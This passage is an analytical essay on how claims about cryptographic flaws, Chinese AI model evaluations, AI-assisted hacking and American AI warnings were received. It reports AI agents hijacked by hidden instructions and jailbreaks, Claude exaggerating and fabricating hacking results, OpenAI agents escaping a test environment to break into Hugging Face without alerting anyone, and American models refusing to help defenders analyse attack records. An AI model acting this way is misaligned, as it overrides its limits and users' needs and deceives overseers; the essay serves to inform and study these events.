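The delegates objected not only to the NSA's involvement but also to the original paper, which explained little about why the agency had chosen this design or how it had tested it. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, said the agency had not answered basic technical questions. The designers published fuller notes in 2017, after delegates had pressed them. Codebreakers may have good reason to hide their methods, so the missing explanations proved little, but the NSA was asking delegates to trust the design without information that other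 designers routinely supply.

A delegate could therefore think Simon and Speck were probably sound and still vote against them. ISO had already approved other ciphers for small devices, so rejecting these two would have done little harm, while a hidden weakness in an international standard could have lasted for decades.

A different ISO committee still included both ciphers in standards for radio tags. Google added Speck to Linux in 2018 for use on cheap Android phones, then abandoned it after objections and designed a replacement.

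The NSA's older record is mixed, too. In the 1970s it made unexplained changes to the Data Encryption Standard, and critics suspected a trapdoor. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the changes had strengthened the cipher against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher.

### The dispute over post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet traffic. In August 2024, after an eight-year public competition, NIST published ML-KEM, a replacement method for exchanging keys. Most of its designers were academics working in Europe. ML-KEM generates its main public values afresh for each key, so it has no fixed point Q that could hide a trapdoor.

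The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has been the most persistent critic of the NSA's role. He sued NIST for records of its dealings with the agency, and in 2023 he accused NIST of a calculation error that overstated the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM. NIST disagreed. In 2025 the dispute moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet protocols, where a working group adopted a draft for using ML-KEM by itself in secure web connections. Most deployed systems use a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker must break both.

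Bernstein argued that the NSA's purchasing rules were driving the change and that the group had overridden substantial opposition. Supporters replied that a single method is simpler and leaves less room for programming errors, and that anyone could keep using hybrids. The German and French cybersecurity agencies recommend hybrids, while the NSA does not require them.

Readers can judge the technical argument for hybrids without deciding whether the NSA is sincere. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, although experts had studied it for years. A hybrid would have kept SIKE's users safe against today's computers, which is a good reason to prefer hybrids. Bernstein has an interest as well, since he designed the elliptic-curve method that most hybrids use and worked on a competitor to ML-KEM. Readers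 should discount his motive as they do the agency's, and they can check his arithmetic in the same way.

### Evidence and outcomes

| Claim or proposal | What others could check | Reception | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVERC: Volt Typhoon is an American invention | Public data on files and addresses | Cited firms rejected it | Reported, ambiguous Chinese acknowledgement |
| Pangu Lab: Linux malware is the NSA's | Detailed analysis and a leaked key | Largely accepted | No official confirmation |
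| CNCERT: the NSA hacked the time centre | Server addresses, but not the tools | Interest and caution | Unresolved |
| Kaspersky: iPhones contain exploited flaws | Server addresses, a detection tool, the flaws | Accepted | Apple fixed them |
| FSB: Apple helped the NSA | Nothing | Set aside | No evidence published |
| Shumow and Ferguson: Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a trapdoor | The full mathematics | Accepted by cryptographers, ignored by RSA | Leaks supported intent, and NIST withdrew it |
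| NSA: Simon and Speck are secure | The ciphers, with a late explanation of the design | Blocked at ISO | No known break |

When judging claims about flaws, specialists gave more weight to the evidence than to the country the claim came from. They accepted findings from a Chinese laboratory and from a Russian company that the US government distrusted, but they rejected the NSA's ciphers even though nobody could break them. The NSA and the FSB both fared badly because they asked people to rely on their word.

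Specialists were less even-handed about attribution. In 2023, Western specialists generally accepted that Volt Typhoon was Chinese, though the governments had published no more evidence for this than CNCERT later did for its attribution in the time centre case, and arguably less. The agencies' better record justified some of the difference, as did the later findings of competing security firms. But nearly all of those firms were Western. An engineer in Shanghai could reasonably see them as less independent of Washington than an engineer in London would, and see Antiy and Qihoo 360 as more independent of Beijing.

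## How specialists received AI findings about Chinese labs and hackers

Western specialists judged flaw claims from China, Russia and the NSA mostly by what they could check. Of two American findings about Chinese labs and hackers, one was easy to check and the other was hard. In September 2025 a US government laboratory reported weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Six weeks later the American AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies, but it published almost none of its evidence.

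### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test advanced Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

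The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

CAISI tested AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for instance by reading and sending email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model answers when it should refuse. With one common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models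 also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI reported flaws in DeepSeek's models but did not accuse the company of planting them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in the press release. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported CAISI's caution that the results were preliminary and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

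Opponents of Chinese technology quickly used the findings to support their case. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said they confirmed longstanding warnings and called the situation "like Huawei on steroids". The comparison fits in a way he may not have intended, because the British inspectors had also found many flaws in Huawei's code without showing that anyone had put them there for Beijing.

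### Hartford's objections

Eric Hartford, an independent developer of open models, replied with an angry essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, in which he called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". In his best argument, he accepted most of the numbers but thought CAISI had chosen comparisons that made ordinary weaknesses look specific to Chinese models. It had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, as well as older American models, and it had not tested American models for American bias. He also objected that outsiders could not reproduce its results on private benchmarks, and that its warnings blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app and running a downloaded copy.

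Hartford disclosed an interest of his own. He makes "uncensored" models, so he is unlikely to see a low refusal rate as a defect.

He repeatedly pointed out that there was no evidence of a backdoor. He was right, but he was mainly rebutting claims he had seen online, since CAISI had not reported one. He told readers to run the model on their own machine and watch for network traffic. That test would refute a claim that the downloaded model spies on its users, but it would not show whether the model can be hijacked. A local model that can read its owner's email may still obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message.

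His complaint about missing comparisons was partly mistaken, since gpt-oss is an American open-weight model. But CAISI's own figures support his broader point. In a table it published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks and lost only on the two cybersecurity ones. Lutnick's remark that American AI "dominates" was true of America's best closed models, but hardly of gpt-oss, the American model that someone looking for a model to download would have compared with DeepSeek.

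On security, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) makes almost exactly the comparison Hartford wanted. The researchers, who work for the American network equipment company Cisco, attacked eight open-weight models with automated prompts, some in a single message and others over a longer conversation. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Country | Single message | Conversation |
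|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | United States | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | China | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | China | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | United States | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | United States | 15% | 26% |

DeepSeek did badly, but Meta's model did worse in conversations, and the results did not split between Chinese and American models. Openness does not explain the results either, since the most robust models in conversation were also open. Cisco's researchers thought the developers' priorities mattered most. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when every model looks weak, but it has no obvious reason to rank Meta below DeepSeek. This makes the ranking more credible than the percentages.

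Closed American models also varied widely. In a later Cisco test of 15 of them, conversational attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, gave DeepSeek-R1 83 out of 100 for resisting one set of jailbreaks and 11 for resisting another that adapts to the model's replies. R1's overall score of 52 was about the same as that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o (51) and far below GPT-5's (90). So the gap CAISI found between DeepSeek and GPT-5 was real, but it was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's older and newer models. Four newer Chinese models, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, scored about 99, higher than any American model in the table.

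Other tests found safety problems in Chinese models but no consistent gap between Chinese and American ones. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 45% of the time against one version of DeepSeek V3.2 and 10% of the time against another. *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for use in education, found that Chinese models refused at least 94.7% of the requests in one family of refusal tasks, while American models refused about half or fewer. Under adversarial prompts, however, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

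On censorship, outside researchers largely agree with CAISI. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) treats R1-0528 and two other leading Chinese models as censored, and its experiments got more truthful answers from them with simple changes to the prompt. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a search of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that found an internal feature tied to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened the feature while the models answered 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The sample questions are published, so a Chinese critic who objects that an American model graded the answers could run them with a different judge.

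Hartford did not deny the censorship, but he thought it was unsurprising in a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese law, and not a security problem. His complaint that nobody had tested American models for American bias is fair, but it is about what CAISI chose to study. The DeepSeek result would still be true if American models were also biased.

### Which findings anyone could rerun

DeepSeek's largest models are too big for an ordinary computer, but anyone can rent suitable hardware and test the same weights that CAISI tested. Getting the questions CAISI used is harder. The table shows which parts of each 2025 finding outsiders could repeat and which they had to take on trust.

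| Finding | Open to outsiders | Not open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker at software and cybersecurity | Public benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench Verified | Scores on CAISI's private benchmarks |
| More expensive | Public prices and public benchmarks | Costs on private tasks |
| 12 times easier to hijack | Public attacks on an agent of the tester's own | CAISI's hijacking scenarios |
| 94% compliance under a jailbreak | Similar tests with public jailbreaks | Any unpublished requests |
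| Four times as many party narratives | Sensitive questions of the tester's own | CAISI's exact questions and scoring, where unpublished |

Outsiders could therefore test the direction of every finding but not always its exact size. Multiples such as "12 times" deserve the most caution because they depend on both the private scenarios and the models chosen for comparison.

Hartford said that results from secret benchmarks are not science. But when benchmark questions are public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. Keeping the questions secret avoids this problem but requires readers to trust the tester.

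CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed how much the choice of tests can matter. DeepSeek's own report put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On public science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%. A sceptic who ignored PortBench would still find a gap on a public set of hacking puzzles, where V4 scored 32% and Opus 46%, although CAISI estimated V4's score from only some of the puzzles.

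### How CAISI's later findings compared

CAISI's staff took more precautions in the V4 evaluation than the 2025 press release had mentioned. They chose their benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model properly. They also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Readers have good reason to believe this cost finding, because it reversed the 2025 one and was unwelcome to a department that wanted to sell American AI.

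The other evaluations were also mixed. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. K2 also beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, which comes from Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help develop working attacks in ten test tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

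The GLM-5.2 results also show a limit of all such comparisons. CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers with nothing added, but tested the American models as their makers sell them, with extra filters. CAISI disclosed this in its report and noted that the companies' own services might give different results. The difference matters to a business choosing between the two, but it is weaker evidence about which laboratory trained its model more carefully. Hartford recommended that developers add their own filters, which works for honest users. A malicious user would leave them off, and can also remove the refusals from any open-weight model.

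In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2. AISI's co-authorship adds some credibility because British and American officials had read the Huawei evidence differently, though a reader in Beijing would still see the two countries as allies.

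### Pressure on the agency

The documented political pressure on CAISI was mostly over who ran the agency and whether it could publish at all. Critics who distrusted CAISI had expected politicians to push it towards harsher findings about China.

CAISI began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In his statement on renaming it in 2025, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days before the administration reportedly pushed him out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

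In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House objecting to the pause and asking it to let CAISI's staff publish (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help the whole research community, and he praised the staff for exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A Chinese engineer reading the letter would notice that Budd defended publication partly because it was useful against Chinese products.

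The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out within weeks of the letter. Both use American models as the baseline, so readers learn about those models' weaknesses only in passing. Hartford's charge of selective attention is therefore stronger against the publishing programme as a whole than against any single number.

### Anthropic's account of a Chinese hacking campaign

Unlike CAISI's critics, who could download the models, Anthropic's critics had only a 13-page document to examine. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September. Hackers whom Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. They had persuaded Claude that they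 were carrying out legitimate security tests.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. It believed this was the first documented large-scale attack that an AI had carried out largely without human intervention. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

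Anthropic went against its own interest by admitting that its product had been misused, but the report also served as an advertisement. In it, Anthropic said that AI agents could do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, and that Claude's abilities made it crucial for defence.

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the report. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise, and The Stack collected similar complaints. The consultant Kostas T summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist known as djnn wrote that it "smells like bullshit" because so little of it was verifiable.

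Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This helped those partners, but other organisations could not search their own records for the indicators, and sceptics could not check Anthropic's account.

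Some specialists defended Anthropic in part. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought the report showed that AI gave attackers advantages in speed and scale.

The most prominent criticism of Anthropic's motives came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told Senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". LeCun had an interest too, since his employer published open-weight models. Anthropic did not call for such rules in its report. It recommended better detection, information sharing and stronger safeguards,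 and the hackers had misused a closed model. The report could still help a campaign for regulation, but LeCun's accusation did not address whether the attack had happened as described.

### Autonomy and attribution

Klein's interview clarified Anthropic's claim about autonomy. He called the operation "not fully automatic" and said that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. Claude also had to wait for human review between stages. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

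The 80% to 90% figure covers tactical work during the attacks, not that preparation. In one example from the report, Claude worked on a task for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. That is consistent with the estimate, but minutes are a poor measure of the judgement involved. Anthropic also argued that a rate of several operations per second proved the model was acting autonomously. Nobody could have been typing each request at that rate, but either Claude or the hackers' own software could have been deciding what to do next.

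Later tests made the general claim much more plausible. British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable closed models then available. By mid-2026, publicly released models could carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks by themselves. This does not confirm the account of what Claude did in September 2025, but critics could no longer reject it on the ground that such models only automate simple tasks.

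Attribution remains harder to judge. Klein cited overlaps with the servers and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. Working hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful intruder can imitate a schedule. The overlaps would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need the data to assess them.

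Several specialists thought the story was odd. The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Saade thought a state group would more likely have used a private model, since a large American company would probably catch it, and suggested that the hackers may have wanted attention. CAISI's tests of models available in 2025 suggest a simpler answer to The Grugq's question. Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 67% of the tasks on one cybersecurity benchmark and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 37%, so hackers who wanted results had a reason to risk being caught.

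In October 2025 the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators, had independently reported with high confidence that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models in its operations. That makes Anthropic's attribution more plausible, but Volexity's was a different investigation and does not confirm who was behind this campaign.

### The distillation accusation

In February 2026, Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 accounts to obtain some 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Many commentators were hostile, and some replied that American AI companies had trained on other people's writing without asking. China's commerce ministry later issued a denial concerning Kimi K3.

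The figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach legitimately in a few months, so the volume alone proves little. The pattern of the questions, and signs that one organisation controlled many accounts, would be better evidence. Anthropic has those records, and the accused laboratories have the other evidence needed, their training data. Outsiders can compare the models' answers, but a resemblance is only a hint, because text written by Claude is now common on the internet and any developer may have collected it.

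The charge of hypocrisy may affect whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but it is not evidence about what the Chinese laboratories did. Beijing's denial is not informative by itself either, since the ministry would probably have issued one whether or not the accusations were true. Readers have a better reason for caution because the accusations could lead to sanctions that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. MeriTalk reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration was considering such sanctions on Chinese AI firms over distillation.

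### Criticism of evidence, motive and remedy

| Criticism | Aimed at | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI used private benchmarks | Evidence | Sound for exact figures, weaker for the direction of the findings |
| CAISI left out comparable open models | Evidence | Partly right, as Cisco's results show |
| CAISI found no backdoor | Evidence | True, but CAISI had not claimed one |
| CAISI's report was industrial policy | Motive | Fits Lutnick's statement, but leaves the test results standing |
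| CAISI wanted to discourage use of Chinese open models | Remedy | Fits how politicians used the report |
| Anthropic published no indicators | Evidence | Sound |
| Anthropic was showing off Claude | Motive | Plausible, and compatible with a true account |
| Anthropic wanted open models regulated away | Motive and remedy | The report makes no such request |
| Anthropic's distillation complaint was hypocritical | Motive | Irrelevant to whether the copying happened |

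The response to Anthropic's next major report suggests that many critics of the earlier evidence were sincere. In September, Anthropic (2026) described hackers using Claude against Ukrainian and European targets and connected them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This time it published indicators of compromise and detailed analysis of several campaigns. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts had largely applauded the report, though Anthropic still gave no overall figures for the misuse it was detecting.

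Anthropic's commercial motive had not changed in ten months, so the fuller disclosure probably contributed to the warmer reception. The comparison is imperfect, because Midnight Blizzard was already well documented and specialists had by then seen more evidence of what AI could do in an attack. Western experts may also find accusations against Russia easier to accept than accusations against China.

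## How American AI warnings were received in Beijing and Washington

In the summer of 2026, American AI companies published more alarming findings about their own systems, and Chinese readers had to decide how far to believe a rival's warnings about itself. In one documented incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another American company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in an essay as a reason to slow AI development, and also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Since the essay drew much of its evidence from the incident, a reader who accepted the account of the incident but rejected the essay was probably reacting to what Amodei had added.

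### The Hugging Face incident in the Chinese press

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, and none of them alerted a human. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Both reports also came out in Chinese.

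Foreign readers had good reason to believe the warnings because OpenAI was admitting its own failure, the victim had confirmed the break-in, and outsiders had investigated it.

ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, followed the coverage in China. On 29 August *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a prominent report that relied heavily on the two investigations and on Western journalism. The reporters repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning to the world, and asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from working together in ways that amplify risks. Their language was strong but technical, and they did not use the story to argue for a policy. In a second article the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who advised treating every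 agent as a potential insider threat.

Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, had already published two commentaries in July. He worried most about the agents' persistence. A human hacker who fails several hundred times may give up, he wrote, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still break in on the next attempt, so AI has changed both the cost and the skill of attacking. He wanted companies to set firm limits in advance on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access.

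Zhou also asked for stricter disclosure of AI incidents that separates confirmed facts from speculation, because AI can now produce technical analysis that looks professional but may be worthless. Western specialists had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers the previous November. Zhou's company sells protection against such attacks, so he had a commercial interest in the threat. But the company had also joined in accusing the NSA of hacking, and he could easily have turned this incident into another story about American misconduct.

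### The claim that a Chinese model "saved the day"

Other Chinese commentators framed the incident as a matter of national rivalry. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack records, the leading American models refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. State-led accounts on Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help.

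The exaggeration of GLM-5.2's role began outside China. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, took the phrase about reining in the agent from Reuters, and says further down that the model analysed data from the hack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that his company had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and had contained it "very quickly using this model". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the OpenAI and METR reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided significant real-time defence. ChinaTalk concluded that GLM-5.2 had mostly helped to investigate the attack afterwards.

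Jernite was there and Patel was not, so the correction may be slightly too strong. Analyzing the records could have helped staff close off the last of the intrusion. But neither account supports the idea that a Chinese model fought off an American one. Readers who believed it because it flattered their country were uncritical, as were any American supporters of open models who repeated it for their own reasons.

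Chinese commentators had a better argument about the refusals. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, told the Global Times that strict filters shut out defenders who need to study real attacks. But the American evaluators at CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working attacks in their tests, and they listed this among its risks. The model was probably useful to Hugging Face because it would handle dangerous material.

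Zhou argued that companies in critical fields such as security, finance and healthcare need models they can run and control themselves. He thought this was a bigger lesson for China than domestic models beating American ones. His advice also favours Chinese suppliers of downloadable models, but a European hospital could accept it without taking a side between China and the United States.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

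In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he said AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

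He proposed three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

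Amodei had changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) recalled that in January Amodei had called slowing down fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel described the commitment on evaluators as modest, but the first that any laboratory had made unilaterally.

The essay's passages on China caused most of the trouble. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the main ones. Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese lead, he wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that the Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and that even if those risks did not materialise, China could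 dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

Anthropic had wanted chip controls long before the incident. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had barred companies with majority owners in China, wherever in the world those companies were. In a later policy paper, the company urged Washington to defend its lead in computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cited an outside analysis projecting that Huawei would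 reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026.

Under the odds rule, the parts of the essay differ in their value as evidence. Anthropic was asking for chip controls before any agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it would presumably have kept asking if they hadn't. For a Chinese reader, the request is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that AI is escaping control. The call to slow down is more informative, since Amodei had rejected the idea eight months earlier.

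### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government responded on Monday 14 September. The Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) quoted Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Chinese state media described Amodei's plan as a Cold War script.

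Global Times quoted three researchers who developed the charge. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei openly sought to widen America's lead while accepting that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

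Stan observed that the commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The mistake is understandable because the United States already restricted chip sales to China, and Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead.

None of these replies disputed that AI agents could escape control. On the same day, Global Times published Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), which presents the American companies' recent disclosures as facts. It mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It also attacks Amodei for wanting to preserve America's lead. Accepting a company's admissions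 while discounting its accusations is roughly the right response under the theory of motivated sources. A state newspaper had other reasons to do so, because the admissions embarrassed American companies.

Critics outside China also objected to Amodei's framing. The American journalist Alex Shultz (2026), writing in the newsletter *Hard Reset*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He also saw a contradiction in Amodei's warning that powerful AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state.

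That last criticism is only partly fair. Amodei had covered both cases, saying that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and would gain military power if they kept control. But American projects face the same two possibilities, and he treated a democratic lead as the safe outcome. A reader in Beijing had no reason to share that assumption.

### A DeepSeek engineer's answer

Chinese engineers reacted more angrily than the foreign ministry. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a post on his personal blog about living with AI that surpasses human ability. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of it. Liu imagined one future in which AI raises everyone's standard of living, and another, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He did not trust Anthropic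 or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He wrote that Anthropic controlling it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Zhang called the comparison abhorrent, but thought Liu probably considered it a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. The post spread widely, and Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down. Replies on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technologists talk, were overwhelmingly supportive. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major AI risks as stale alarmism.

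Liu took the power of AI seriously. He specialises in kernels, small programs that make the hardware run fast, and he expected AI to match his work within six months or a year. He kept going because other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down, so he saw no choice but to join the "arms race". In January, Amodei had given much the same reason for thinking a slowdown was impossible. The two men agreed on the speed of progress and the pressure to keep up, but each said the other's side must not win.

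Many of Liu's supporters went further than he had and dismissed the risk of AI agents escaping control because Amodei had raised it. Opposing Anthropic's chip policy is not a reason to doubt that risk, and by then OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face had all described a case of it. It is hard to say how common this reaction was among engineers, because people who comment on a viral post mostly agree with it, and a DeepSeek employee who shared Amodei's worries would have had little reason to join in.

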